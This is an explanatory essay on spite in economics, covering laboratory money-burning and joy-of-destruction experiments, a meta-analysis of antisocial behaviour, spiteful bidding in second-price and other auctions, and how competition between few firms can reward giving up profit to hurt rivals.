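Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, ran the original game with 116 people, mostly students, who sat in groups of four at computers behind screens. In each of ten rounds, two people in each group received 100 doblons, a laboratory currency worth 0.6 pence each, and the other two received 130. All four could bet any of their doblons on a one-in-three chance of winning twice their stake. After the betting, the two who received more each round got another 500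 doblons. Everyone knew that these two got more only because their surnames came first in the alphabet. They ended up with about £11 each on average, and the other two with about £6.

Each person could then destroy as much of anyone's money as they liked. The price was 2, 5, 10 or 25 pence per pound destroyed, depending on the session. People who did this got nothing back, and there were no later rounds in which a reputation could help them.

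At Warwick University, where most of the sessions took place, 62.5 per cent of subjects burned something, and the average subject lost nearly half of their earnings. Zizzo and Oswald had expected a price of 25 pence to stop most of the burning. The share of subjects who burned did not fall at that price, but they destroyed less, about 525 doblons on average compared with 940 at the lower prices. A fixed spite weight θ does not fit this well, because anyone with a θ between 0.02 and 0.25 should burn at the lowest price but not at the highest.

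The burners mostly targeted the richest person in the group. Those who had received no gift seem to have cared mainly about how the others got their money. They burned a much larger share of the doblons others had received as gifts than of those won by betting, and nearly nine in ten of the burners among them burned at least as much from the two people who had received gifts as from the other person who had not.

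The favoured pair burned money too, which is harder to explain by envy. Zizzo and Oswald suspect that many of them expected an attack and wanted to retaliate in advance. One wrote afterwards that the other players were obviously going to burn the gift, and added, "So I fried them first".

One rule of the experiment could have made burning free. If a subject's final balance was negative, the computer raised it to zero, so burning cost nothing to someone who expected to lose everything anyway. Homo economicus would then be indifferent between burning and not burning. But about a quarter of subjects went bankrupt, both among those who had burned and among those who hadn't, so Zizzo and Oswald doubt that the rule distorted the results.

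All this burning was spite, because the burners paid for it and got no money in return. But they had reason for resentment or fear, so their behavior doesn't show whether they would have harmed someone who had given them no such reason.

### Equal sums and hidden harm

Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, tried to remove those grounds with a "joy-of-destruction game", in which both players can expect to earn the same. They put 40 students at Tilburg University into fixed, anonymous pairs for eight or ten rounds. In each round, a student earned money by filling in one to three questionnaires about magazine advertisements, with the number decided by chance. He could then destroy up to 80 cents of his partner's earnings at no cost to himself.

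In one version, the partner could see exactly how much the student had destroyed. In the other, chance also destroyed between nothing and €1.60, so the partner usually could not tell whether the student was to blame. Students destroyed money in 8.5 per cent of decisions when their partner could see it, and in 39.4 per cent when the random losses could conceal it. Students who had drawn few questionnaires, and so were probably poorer than their partners, did not destroy more than the others.

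Abbink and Sadrieh attribute the hidden destruction to the pleasure of being nasty. But destroying money was free, so this was costless harm rather than spite, and the results are compatible with self-interest. The visible version gave selfish students a reason to behave well, since their partners could retaliate in the next round. Destruction jumped in the last round of both versions, when retaliation was no longer possible. Abbink and Sadrieh also concede that students may have destroyed money because they expected their partners to do the same. With only 20 pairs, a few vindictive ones could have changed the averages substantially.

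Klaus Abbink and Benedikt Herrmann dealt with two of these problems in 2011 by having subjects play a single round and pay for the damage. Destroying five units cost one, as in the $10 game, so Homo economicus would never have paid. According to Jeon and Mago's (2026) review of joy-of-destruction experiments, *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, 10 per cent of subjects paid when the victim would know that someone had caused the loss, and 25.8 per cent paid when the loss might have been due to chance.

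The gap between hidden and visible harm may not be reliable. Staněk, Krčál and Čellárová (2025), in *Money burning is driven by reciprocity rather than spite*, repeated the comparison with 300 Czech and Slovak students and found no significant difference, although a sample of that size had a 93 per cent chance of detecting one as large as Abbink and Herrmann's. Only 8.6 per cent of the students burned money, even though burning was free.

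### The average of 95 studies

*Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants in 38 countries. On average, people destroyed money in about 30 per cent of the cases where they could, and destroyed about 20 per cent of the maximum possible amount.

Karakostas and colleagues wanted to count only harm that a selfish player would not choose, so in tournaments like Harbring and Irlenbusch's, they subtracted the sabotage that the selfish model predicts. They left out the ultimatum game because the number of refusals depends on what proposers offer, and proposers usually avoid offers that responders would reject. They also left out games in which people can punish those who contribute little to a common fund but nobody can retaliate, because punishers may hope to make the others contribute more. Finally, they excluded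 auctions like Kimbrough and Reiss's because people also bid too much by mistake.

The 30 per cent is still an average of very different situations. In some of these games harming someone costs nothing, in others the victim is richer, and in many the victim can attack as well. The figure is also a share of decisions, so it does not mean that 30 per cent of people are spiteful.

The type of game made the most difference. In vendetta games, two players take turns and can reduce each other's money or chances in a lottery, at a cost to themselves. They did so in 60 per cent of decisions. In common-fund games with rounds of punishment and counter-punishment, people harmed others in only 14 per cent of decisions and destroyed 6 per cent of the most they could have destroyed.

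Having to pay had a weaker effect. In the 51 studies of money-burning and joy-of-destruction games, people burned money less often when they had to pay, but they did not destroy a smaller share of it. Across all 95 studies, having to pay made no clear difference. Karakostas and colleagues could record only whether people had to pay to do harm, because the games were too different to compare prices.

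People did harm about 15 percentage points less often when other participants or the experimenters could see them, though this estimate is imprecise. There was no similar drop when only the victim could see. This fits with the results of Staněk and colleagues, who did not find a difference between hidden and visible burning, since their visible version revealed the burner's choice only to the victim.

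Destruction was about 15 percentage points more common in experiments outside the laboratory than in those inside it, and people online destroyed a larger share of the money than people in laboratories. Journals do not seem to have favoured studies that found more destruction. If anything, subjects in published studies destroyed less than those in unpublished ones.

### Five motives in one formula

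Jeon and Mago put the possible motives for burning into a single utility function. In simplified form it is

U = π + s + αx + βdx + rx

Here π is the money the player ends up with, d is the damage he can do, and x is 1 if he does it and 0 if he does not. s is how he feels about his money compared with the other player's, α is the pleasure he gets from the act itself, and β is the pleasure he gets from each dollar of damage. r is his wish to hurt someone because they have attacked him or he thinks they will.

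Homo economicus cares only about π. Leaving s aside, anyone else will pay $1 to destroy $5 if α + 5β + r is above 1. Like the spite weight θ, β is the value a person places on each dollar of damage, so someone with a high β cares how much damage his money does. The amount doesn't matter to someone with a high α. If his α is 1.50, he will pay $1 to destroy either $5 or five cents.

This may help to explain Zizzo and Oswald's odd result about prices. Their subjects chose how much to burn, so someone who enjoyed the act could do it for a penny or two at any of the four prices, and the price would hardly affect the decision to burn. But α cannot explain why subjects burned several pounds' worth of other people's money when burning a few pence would have been enough.

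### Unfairness matters more than inequality

Karakostas and colleagues found no consistent sign that people burn more money when sums are unequal, as they should if they burn it mainly because others have more. In some of their estimates, unequal sums went with less burning. People did burn money less often when everyone had earned their money by a fair procedure, by about 9 percentage points in the money-burning and joy-of-destruction games.

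An experiment by Kerstin Grosch and Holger Rau, which Jeon and Mago describe, suggests why. Everyone did the same work, but only some people got paid. Those who got nothing could then destroy the earnings of someone who had been paid, even though that person had not made the payment rule. They destroyed more when the rule ignored performance and discriminated against them than when it rewarded good work or paid people at random.

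People also bring grievances into experiments from outside. Subhasish Chowdhury and colleagues found that Americans destroyed more of a stranger's money when they knew which political party the stranger supported. But when Dora Simunovic and colleagues sorted people into groups arbitrarily, people harmed members of their own group as often as they harmed outsiders.

### Fear of an attack

Experimenters can test how much burning comes from fear by letting only one player attack. Jeon and Mago report that in a 2014 experiment by Abbink and Thomas de Haan, pairs built up earnings over several rounds, and a player could pay to "deactivate" the other, which destroyed the victim's earnings and left him unable to strike back. When both could attack, 77.8 per cent of the players or pairs did, mostly in the first round, but nobody attacked when only one could. In a one-round version by Simunovic and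 colleagues, about half attacked when both could and 4 per cent when only one could. Most of the would-be attackers chose to defend themselves instead when they had that option.

A selfish player can have a good reason to attack in these first-strike games. Suppose an attack costs $1, being attacked costs $5, and whoever strikes first is safe. A player who cares only about money should strike if he thinks the chance of being attacked is above 20 per cent. So the attacks do not show that people are willing to lose money to hurt others. The near absence of one-sided attacks is much better evidence about spite, and it favours the selfish model.

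Burning in the $10 game gives no such protection, but people who fear an attack can still burn to hit back or to avoid ending up behind. In Abbink and Herrmann's experiment, the other player was expected to burn money by 85.7 per cent of the people who burned openly and 56.3 per cent of those who burned when chance could hide what they did. *An experimental investigation on the dark side of emotions and its aftereffects* also reports, from a game with 172 people, that expecting an attack and having a manipulative personality each made people more likely to burn.

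These figures may exaggerate the role of fear, because spiteful people may assume that others are spiteful too. Sebastian Prediger and colleagues studied herders in southern Namibia. Among those who did not expect to lose anything, 22 per cent burned money in the areas with poor grazing, compared with 7 per cent in the better areas. Prediger and colleagues think that living with scarcity and competition had made people more hostile.

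Staněk and colleagues tried to sort people by motive. Students played the ordinary game and also said whether they would burn a partner's money if the partner had burned someone's, and if the partner had not. They could also burn half the money of a richer person who had no decision to make, which would leave both with the same amount.

| What the student did | Likely motive | Share of 300 students |
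|---|---|---|
| Never burned | Self-interest or kindness | 45.3% |
| Burned only if the partner had burned | Hitting back | 45% |
| Burned if the partner had burned, and also to equalise | Dislike of inequality | 6% |
| Always burned | Spite | 1.7% |
| Made inconsistent choices | Unclear | 2% |

Only five students burned every time. Of the 26 who burned in the ordinary game, 15 were in the group that hit back. But burning was free, so many of the students who hit back might have refused to pay for it. A selfish student could also be in any row of the table, though it would be surprising if nearly half of all students chose the same rule about revenge by chance.

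Other experiments in which only one player can burn have found more burning. Jeon and Mago report that 15.5 per cent of subjects burned in a 2012 study by Esther Kessler and colleagues, and about 11 per cent in Chowdhury and colleagues' online study, where burning was free and subjects knew nothing about the victim. Zizzo ran a one-sided version of his game in 2003, and people burned less and were more sensitive to the price than when everyone could burn.

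### When the other person has done nothing

In *Nastiness in Groups*, Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues (2024) gave 795 Slovak students €10 each and let them pay 50 cents to destroy €5 of a stranger's money. Each student had to say what they would do if they knew the stranger had chosen not to destroy any of theirs. Students who still chose to destroy money could not have been retaliating, afraid of an attack or trying to catch up with the stranger. Of those who decided alone, 4 per cent destroyed the stranger's money.

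In a sample of 4,243 Slovak adults, 13 per cent paid 20 cents to destroy €1 of a stranger's money. Bauer and colleagues worried that the game itself might encourage people to harm others, because it offered them nothing else to do and presented the stranger as a possible enemy. They ran it again with a new sample of adults, gave the stranger no decision to make, and added the option of paying 20 cents to give the stranger €1. This time only 3.3 per cent destroyed money, while 14.7 per cent gave it. When both options were free, about 5 per cent destroyed money.

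It is not clear which change made the difference. In another experiment with 808 adults and a passive stranger, 4 per cent burned when they could only burn or do nothing, and 3.2 per cent burned when they could also give. This suggests that the passive stranger mattered more than the option to give, but the samples came from different years, and the difference between the two rates could easily be due to chance.

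Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, found slightly more burning in a similar test. Their 346 online participants, most of whom saw made-up reports of what earlier players had done, could pay one point to take three from a stranger or to give the stranger three. Of the participants, 8.4 per cent took points, 25.1 per cent did nothing and 66.5 per cent gave. The 8.4 per cent may be too high, because only nine of the 16 takers who later reported their choice did so correctly. The other seven may have been confused or ashamed.

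These experiments are close to the test that Levine proposed, but the results fit his estimates poorly. His estimates imply that 72 per cent of people will burn a stranger's money when it costs them 20 cents per dollar burned, and that 20 per cent will when it costs a third of a dollar. Fehr and Schmidt's model does better with the Slovak adults, who had the same money as the stranger. It predicts that none of them will burn, though a few did.

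### Burning in groups

People are more willing to do harm when nobody can tell who was responsible. Bauer and colleagues told some students that they belonged to a group of three strangers, that one member's decision would count for the whole group, and that nobody would learn whose it was. The share who burned the money of people who had left theirs alone rose from 4 to 13 per cent. It rose from 13 to 21 per cent among adults, and from 3.3 to 5.2 per cent in the version with a passive stranger and the option to give.

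A fixed spite weight does not explain this. A member's decision counts only one time in three, so he expects a third of the cost and a third of the damage, and the trade-off is the same. Someone who enjoys choosing to do harm, whether or not it happens, would find burning more attractive in a group, because he has the pleasure every time and pays only one time in three. But that would be equally true when group members could see one another's choices, and only 7 per cent burned then.

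Bauer and colleagues think people feel less responsible when they decide as part of a group. But when groups of three had to talk and agree on a decision, only 2 per cent of the groups burned. Of the few groups in which most members had wanted to burn, 89 per cent decided not to. People seem to find it hard to argue openly for hurting a stranger, and most of the adults thought others would disapprove of it.

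### Boredom, mistakes and the experimenter

Some subjects may burn money because they want something to do during an experiment. Julia Müller and colleagues found that people burned much less when they had another activity, and that burning almost disappeared when the researchers described it as reducing the whole group's money. But Bauer and colleagues also let adults change the colour of a smiley face, which harmed nobody. People in groups were no more likely to change it than people on their own, so a greater urge to act cannot explain why groups burned more.

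Karakostas and colleagues found more destruction in studies that asked people in advance how they would respond to each possible move by the other player. Staněk and colleagues used this method to identify the students who retaliated, so they may have overestimated how many there were.

People may also burn because they think the experimenter wants them to. Tobias Vorlaufer tested this with 480 people in rural Namibia. When they had to tell the experimenter in person what they did, 15.8 per cent burned. When the experimenter could identify them but did not ask, 29.8 per cent did, and when nobody could identify them, 19.4 per cent did. If people had burned to please the experimenter, having to tell him should have raised the rate, but the rate was lowest in that condition.

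### Punishing people for being generous

In experiments where players contribute to a common fund, they can often pay to reduce others' earnings after seeing what everyone gave. Most punishers target players who gave little, but some target those who gave a lot, which economists call antisocial punishment. This looks like pure spite, since the victim's contribution made the punisher richer.

In 2008, Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter reported results from the same game, played by students in 16 cities around the world. In some cities people punished almost only low contributors, and in others they punished high contributors just as much. Antisocial punishment was more common in countries where people had weaker norms of civic co-operation and less confidence in the rule of law. In some places it was so common that the chance to punish did not help groups co-operate.

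However, the groups stayed together for ten rounds, so low contributors may have been retaliating against people they thought had punished them. Bauer and colleagues note that some players also pre-emptively punished people they expected to punish them. Jeon and Mago mention that players may also punish to gain status. Karakostas and colleagues excluded single rounds of punishment from their average because they could not separate such motives. The city comparison shows that spiteful acts depend heavily on where people live, but it does not show how many people in each city would harm a stranger who had done nothing to them.

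### How many people does the selfish model describe?

In a game where people can only burn others' money or do nothing, both homo economicus and kinder people do nothing. Experiments that also let people give money can distinguish between them.

| Experiment | Price per dollar destroyed | Could the victim burn too? | Burned | Did nothing | Gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zizzo and Oswald, unequal sums | 2 to 25 cents | Yes | 62.5% | 37.5% | Not possible |
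| Abbink and Herrmann, hidden | 20 cents | Yes | 25.8% | 74.2% | Not possible |
| Abbink and Herrmann, visible | 20 cents | Yes | 10% | 90% | Not possible |
| Bauer and colleagues, adults alone | 20 cents | Yes, but had chosen not to | 13% | 87% | Not possible |
| Bauer and colleagues, students alone | 10 cents | Yes, but had chosen not to | 4% | 96% | Not possible |
| Bauer and colleagues, passive stranger | 20 cents | No | 3.3% | 82% | 14.7% |
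| Watson and colleagues | 33 cents | No | 8.4% | 25.1% | 66.5% |

More than nine in ten people won't pay to hurt a passive stranger, as the selfish model predicts. The model is worse at describing how people treat strangers in general, especially in Watson and colleagues' experiment, where only a quarter behaved as homo economicus would. Most of the rest were generous rather than spiteful. But the participants had just played a game that rewarded trust, and the instructions called the stranger a "partner", which may have made them kinder.

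The sums in these experiments are small. Bauer and colleagues' adults paid 20 cents to burn €1, and Watson and colleagues' participants could earn a bonus of at most 60 US cents. Someone who pays 20 cents to annoy a stranger might not pay €200 to destroy €1,000 of their savings. Responders in ultimatum games still refused offers when the stakes were high, but they had a reason to be angry. David Masclet and Thérèse Rebière compared real with imaginary money in burning experiments. People destroyed slightly less when the money was real, but they reacted to the price and to differences in wealth in much the same way.

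Laboratory experiments are better at showing what makes people more or less spiteful than at showing how much spite there is in ordinary life. They could overstate it because anonymous subjects don't risk prison or a fight, as a driver who rams a stranger's car does. They could also understate it because the driver is furious about something the stranger did, while a well-designed experiment gives subjects no reason to be angry.

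## What does spite do in auctions?

A bidder who is going to lose an auction can often make the winner pay more. This is a less obvious way to do harm than in a money-burning game, where people have to choose openly to destroy a stranger's money.

The clearest case is the second-price sealed-bid auction, which the economist William Vickrey described in 1961. Everyone submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth $500 to a collector who cares only about his own gain. Bidding $600 instead of $500 changes the result only when the best rival bid is between $500 and $600, and then he pays more than the painting is worth to him. Bidding $400 instead changes the result only when the best rival bid is between $400 and $500, and then he loses a painting he could have bought for less than it was worth to him. So his best bid is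 $500, whatever he expects the others to do.

### The loser sets the price

In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, so a losing bidder can reduce the winner's gain by bidding more. Sharma and Sandholm (2010), in *Asymmetric Spite in Auctions*, give the example of two bidders who value an item at $5 and $10. If both bid their values, the $10 bidder wins, pays $5 and gains $5. If the $5 bidder bids $8 out of spite, he still loses, but his rival gains only $2.

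This costs him nothing if he knows that his rival will bid more than $8. Usually he doesn't know, so he may win by accident and pay more than the item is worth to him. To see how a spiteful person would weigh that risk, suppose two people bid for a painting, and each one's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. One of them values it at $500, has a spite weight θ of 0.5, and expects his rival to bid exactly what the painting is worth to the rival.

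If the spiteful bidder raises his bid from b by one dollar, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the rival's bid lies in that gap. In that case he wins but loses b − 500 dollars. There is also a (1,000 − b) in 1,000 chance that the rival still wins and pays a dollar more, which is worth 50 cents to the spiteful bidder. His expected loss equals his expected gain when b − 500 = 0.5 × (1,000 − b), so he bids about $667. Compared with a truthful bid, this costs him about $14 on average and his rival about $69.

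Bidding a few dollars above his value costs a spiteful bidder almost nothing, because he would rarely win as a result and would overpay by very little when he did. So in the auction, anyone with a θ above zero bids at least slightly more than his value, unless he has the highest value possible, whereas in the $10 game only people with a θ above 0.2 burn money.

### When both bidders are spiteful

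His rival may be spiteful too, and then both will overbid. To find the Nash equilibrium, we assume both bidders have the same θ. We measure values in thousands of dollars, so that they run from 0 to 1, and write b(v) for the bid of someone with value v.

Suppose a bidder raises his bid slightly, to what someone with a slightly higher value would bid. He may now beat a rival whose value is almost the same as his, and he overpays by b(v) − v. The rival would have overpaid by the same amount, so beating her does her a favour, which a spiteful bidder counts as a further cost of θ(b(v) − v). On the other side, the rival has a higher value with probability 1 − v. She then still wins but pays more, at a rate of b′(v), the slope of the bidding rule. In equilibrium the costs and the benefit are equal:

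(1 + θ)(b(v) − v) = θ(1 − v)b′(v)

The solution is a straight line:

b(v) = ((1 + θ)v + θ) / (1 + 2θ)

With θ = 0.5, a bidder with a value of 0.5 bids 0.625, or $625, and both sides of the condition equal 0.1875. With θ = 0, the formula gives b(v) = v, which is what a selfish bidder would bid.

Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis (2003), in *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions*, derive the same rule, with α in place of θ. Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham, in *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, instead weight rivals' losses by α and the bidder's own profit by 1 − α, so their α corresponds to a θ of α/(1 − α). Vetsikas and Jennings (2007) show in *Outperforming the Competition in Multi-Unit Sealed Bid Auctions* that the bid on this scale is (v + α)/(1 + α). A θ of 0.5 corresponds to an α of one third, so the bid is again 0.625.

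Bidders overbid by θ(1 − v)/(1 + 2θ), so those with low values overbid most. They are the most likely to lose and so to set the price someone else pays. When θ is 0.5, the winner pays more than the painting is worth to him in a quarter of auctions. Morgan and colleagues argue that some apparent bidding frenzies could be rational for this reason.

The money a winner loses this way goes to the seller instead of being burned. The bidder who values the item more still wins, so nothing is wasted. The seller's average revenue rises from $333 to $500, and the buyers' average profit falls by half.

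### Other kinds of auction

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays his own bid. A selfish bidder facing one rival bids half his value, to leave himself some profit. A loser's bid doesn't affect the price, so a spiteful bidder can hurt his rival only by winning the item himself. He bids (1 + θ)v/(2 + θ), which is more than the selfish bid but never more than his value.

| Spite weight of both bidders | Second-price: bid by someone with a value of $500 | Second-price: seller's average revenue | First-price: bid by someone with a value of $500 | First-price: seller's average revenue |
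|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $333 | $250 | $333 |
| 0.1 | $542 | $389 | $262 | $349 |
| 0.5 | $625 | $500 | $300 | $400 |
| 1 | $667 | $556 | $333 | $444 |

Brandt and colleagues find that the two formats raise the same revenue only if bidders are all completely selfish or all care only about hurting rivals.

With more than two bidders, spiteful bidders in a second-price auction follow the same bidding rule, because a bid matters only if it is one of the two highest, and then the bidder is in effect facing a single rival. In an English auction, where the price rises until only one bidder is left, they overbid only once a single rival remains. Someone who drops out while several others remain doesn't set the price, so even a spiteful bidder may as well leave when the price reaches his value.

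These results assume that all bidders are equally spiteful. Sharma and Sandholm show that when they aren't, the more spiteful bidder bids as if he were more spiteful than he is, and the other bids as if she were less spiteful than she is. Suppose their spite weights are 0.9 and 0.1. If he values the painting at $400 and she values it at $600, he bids about $683 and she bids about $604, so he wins although she values it more. With weights this far apart, the seller also earns more from a first-price auction than from a second-price one, about $630 on average compared with $490.

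### Harm that costs nothing

A bidder with any θ above zero will give up some money to hurt a rival. Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan (2025), in *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents*, point out that a company's shareholders would not usually tolerate this. The bidders in their model put their own payoff first and harm others only when they lose nothing by it, which is compatible with self-interest.

Aradhye and colleagues study how to sell a single item without giving spiteful bidders a chance to harm others. They require that truthful bidders never lose money. They also require that, when everyone bids truthfully, no bidder can change his bid to gain for himself or to hurt others at no loss to himself. This must hold whatever the bidders' values are.

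They prove that only a "threshold mechanism" meets these conditions. The seller puts the bidders in a fixed order and sets a price for each before seeing any bids. The first person in the order who is willing to pay his price gets the item. Suppose the seller of a painting asks Rosa for $400, then Sam for $300, then Tess for $350. Rosa values it at $380 and refuses. Sam values it at $310 and buys it, although Tess would have paid $900.

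If the winner's bid affected what he paid, he would bid less than the item was worth to him in order to pay less. If a loser's bid affected the price, the loser could push it up without paying anything. So nobody's bid can affect the price, and the seller has to fix it in advance. The seller also can't give the item to the highest bidder, because people who valued it at more than the price would exaggerate their bids to get it.

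Sellers usually want more than this. They may want anonymity, meaning that the result depends on the bids and not on who made them. But Rosa gets the painting whenever she would pay $400, even if she and Tess swap bids. They may also want efficiency, which here means that no loser has bid more than the winner. But Rosa can win with a bid of $401 when Tess has bid $900. Aradhye and colleagues show that adding either requirement rules out every mechanism except the one that never sells the item. This mechanism counts as efficient because there is no winner for a loser to outbid.

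Even weak spite does a lot of damage in ordinary auctions because the losers' bids set the price. In a second-price auction, a loser can bid any amount below the winning bid without affecting his own payoff, so the slightest wish to hurt the winner is enough to change his bid.

However, he can do this safely only if he knows what the winner has bid. When values are secret, overbidding risks winning at a loss, so bidders who put their own payoff first would bid truthfully. The result is so severe partly because it requires an auction to be safe even for people who know one another's bids. This knowledge can matter a lot. If bidders with values of $5 and $10 know each other's values and both have a θ of only 0.1, Sharma and Sandholm calculate that the $5 bidder can safely push the price in an English auction up to about $9.50, because until then his rival would rather win than drop out.

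A threshold mechanism may also suit a seller who doesn't insist on either requirement. With two bidders and values spread evenly from $0 to $1,000, the best prices are $625 for the first bidder in line and $500 for the second. The seller earns about $391 on average, compared with $333 from a truthful second-price auction with no minimum price, but the painting goes unsold 31 per cent of the time. With many bidders, the loss of efficiency almost disappears. The seller could also draw the order by lot to make it fairer. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it covers only rules without randomness.

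Bartling and Netzer (2014), in *An Externality-Robust Auction*, found that paying bidders is another way to protect them. The highest bidder wins and pays his own bid, and every bidder gets a bonus that depends only on his own bid. With two bidders and values from 1 to 100 points, a bid of 50 earns a bonus of 12.25 and a bid of 80 earns 31.60. The bonuses rise just fast enough to make truthful bidding the best choice. A truthful winner pays what the item is worth to him, so he loses nothing if a spiteful rival takes it. But to set the bonuses correctly, the seller has to know how likely each value is, and truthful bidding is best only on average, not for every set of rival bids.

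### Is overbidding really spite?

People in laboratory second-price auctions regularly bid more than their values. To test whether spite was the reason, Bartling and Netzer had 272 people in Zurich each bid in 24 rounds. Some played against another person and others against a computer, which used bids that people had made in earlier sessions.

| Average bid minus value, in points | Against a person | Against a computer |
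|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction | 5.1 | 1.9 |
| Auction with bonuses | −0.4 | 0.1 |

More than half of the overbidding disappeared when there was nobody to hurt. Spite can't explain the remaining 1.9 points, so they must come from mistakes or a love of winning. If people enjoyed beating a person more than beating a computer, they should also have bid more against people in the auction with bonuses, and they didn't.

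Bartling and Netzer also measured how much people liked winning for its own sake, by letting them spend up to 20 points to win a contest with no prize. Participants spent about 8 points on average. Those who spent more tended to overbid more, but the link was clear only among those playing against the computer.

Mistakes probably explain some of the overbidding. Morgan and colleagues cite experiments in which people overbid far less in English auctions than in sealed second-price auctions. In an English auction, bidders can see the price pass their value. In a sealed second-price auction, overbidding often causes no loss because the second-highest bid, which sets the price, turns out to be low anyway. Spite could explain the difference between the two formats only when there are more than two bidders.

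Risk aversion is the usual explanation for overbidding in first-price auctions, since a higher bid makes losing less likely. Morgan and colleagues show that risk-averse and spiteful bidders can bid exactly alike in that format, so we can't tell the two motives apart from their bids. But risk aversion doesn't explain overbidding in second-price auctions, where selfish bidders do best by bidding their true value, however risk-averse they are. In *A pure variation of risk in private-value auctions*, Kirchkamp, Reiss and Sadrieh (2008) reduced the risk that bidders faced. Overbidding fell in first-price auctions, and bids in second-price auctions stayed the same.

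Kirchkamp and Mill (2019), in *Spite vs. risk*, used a second-price all-pay auction to separate spite from risk aversion. The higher of two bidders gets the prize but both pay the lower bid, much like a lawsuit in which both sides run up bills until one gives up. Risk-averse people should bid less than a selfish, risk-neutral bidder would, because they may pay and get nothing. Spiteful people should bid more than that bidder unless they value the prize very highly.

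The 138 students who played this auction in Jena bid too much at all but the highest values, as the spite model predicts. A spite weight of 0.66 fitted their bids best, and allowing for risk aversion did not improve the fit. In a first-price auction with another 106 students, risk aversion seemed to predict bids better than spite did.

A spite weight of 0.66 seems too high for these students. Kirchkamp and Mill also gave them choices that let them reduce another person's payoff. Only 18 per cent ever did so, and only 12 per cent did so when it cost them something. The model gives every bidder the same weight, so the estimate may include mistakes and other motives. Still, Kirchkamp and Mill report that students who scored higher on their measures of spite bid roughly as the theory predicts.

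Another test lets bidders see one another's values. Nishimura, Cason and colleagues (2011), in *Spite and Reciprocity in Auctions*, predict that a spiteful bidder will overbid when he knows that his rival's value is higher than his own. In their experiment, bidders with lower values did overbid more often than those with higher values. But a lower-value bidder who simply wants to win also has to overbid. As Kimbrough and Reiss point out, the subjects didn't know the rival's bid, so anyone who overbid risked winning. Kimbrough and Reiss's own auctions removed that risk.

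Spite probably causes some overbidding, but we can't tell how much from the bids alone. Karakostas and colleagues list many other explanations, including poor arithmetic and inexperience.

### Running up a rival's bill

In August 2020, three groups of companies bid for 5G mobile frequencies in Israel. Cellcom had to pay 30 per cent more than Pelephone for a worse set of frequencies. Its chief executive wrote on Twitter, "We chose not to hurt the others, and they chose to hurt us". Cellcom argued in court that the rules allowed spiteful bidding, and lost. Aradhye and colleagues report a similar result in Switzerland in 2012, when Sunrise paid 34 per cent more than Swisscom for a worse set. These high bills don't prove spite, because a company also pays more when its rivals really want the same frequencies.

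Some spectrum auctions let a company raise what its rivals pay without paying more itself. In a combinatorial clock auction, companies first bid for sets of frequencies as prices rise, and then make a final round of sealed bids. If the first stage has allocated everything, a company can make a final bid that guarantees its own set. Any further bids it makes can only raise what the others pay. Maarten Janssen and Vladimir Karamychev modelled companies that use these bids to raise rivals' costs and found that truthful bidding is no longer an equilibrium.

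A company can have a selfish reason to do this because the bidders will later compete for customers. A licence fee is a one-off payment, so it need not raise the rival's prices, unlike a safety rule that makes every unit more expensive. But if the rival is short of money, it may have to build fewer masts or delay price cuts. Suppose every dollar of profit a rival makes in the auction costs the company five cents in later business. A company that cares only about its own profit will then bid as if it had a θ of 0.05. If values range from $0 to $1 billion and it values a licence at $500 million, it will bid about $523 million.

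When a company bids up the price a rival pays in order to gain an advantage in competing for customers, that is sabotage, though it looks exactly like spite in the bidding records. One way to tell them apart would be to see whether the company also bids up the price for a bidder it will never compete with for customers.

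## Can competition or evolution produce spite that no one intends?

Economists who admit that people don't calculate like homo economicus often defend the model by pointing to competition. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that firms which fail to maximise profit, whatever their owners intend, will lose out to firms that do. The surviving firms should therefore behave like profit-maximisers, even if none of them has ever tried to maximise profit.

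Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that competition can fail to favour firms that maximise profit when there are few enough firms for each to affect the price. A firm may give up some profit in a way that costs its competitors more. This makes it less likely to survive than if it had maximised its profit, but more likely to survive than its competitors.

### Losing money and pulling ahead

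Suppose two firms bottle water from springs that cost nothing to run. The price in dollars is 12 minus the total amount they sell. If one firm sells q and the other sells s, the first earns q(12 − q − s), which is highest when q = (12 − s)/2. When each sells 4, both firms are maximizing profit given what the other sells, so that is the Nash equilibrium for selfish owners. The price is $4 and each firm earns $16.

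Now let firm A change its output while firm B goes on selling 4:

| A sells | Price | A earns | B earns | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $5 | $15 | $20 | −$5 |
| 4 | $4 | $16 | $16 | $0 |
| 5 | $3 | $15 | $12 | $3 |
| 6 | $2 | $12 | $8 | $4 |
| 7 | $1 | $7 | $4 | $3 |

When A sells 5 bottles, A loses $1 and B loses $4. Both get the same price per bottle, so whoever sells more earns more as long as the price is above zero.

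Suppose a firm's chance of surviving a bad year is 5 percentage points for every dollar it earns. If A sells 4, its chance is 80 per cent. If A sells 5, its chance is 75 per cent, but B's falls to 60 per cent. Across 100 towns with a pair of firms like this, about 75 of the firms that sell 5 survive, compared with about 60 of their rivals. If new firms copy the survivors, overproduction will spread. The owners who started it need not have meant any harm. They may have misread the market or just liked big factories.

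If only the lead matters, A wants to maximise

q(12 − q − s) − s(12 − q − s) = (12q − q²) − (12s − s²)

The second bracket doesn't depend on A's output, so A does best by selling 6, whatever B sells. B does the same, the price falls to zero, and neither earns anything. Either firm could earn more by cutting back, but it would then earn less than its rival. If A sold only 3, the price would rise to $3, and A would earn $9 while B earned $18.

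The sellers lose, but their customers gain more than the sellers lose. When each firm sells 4 bottles, people who would pay $3 for one go without, even though it costs nothing to produce. They get one if each firm sells 6. Unlike money-burning, which destroys wealth, this kind of harm removes a waste that selfish firms had created.

### Why numbers matter

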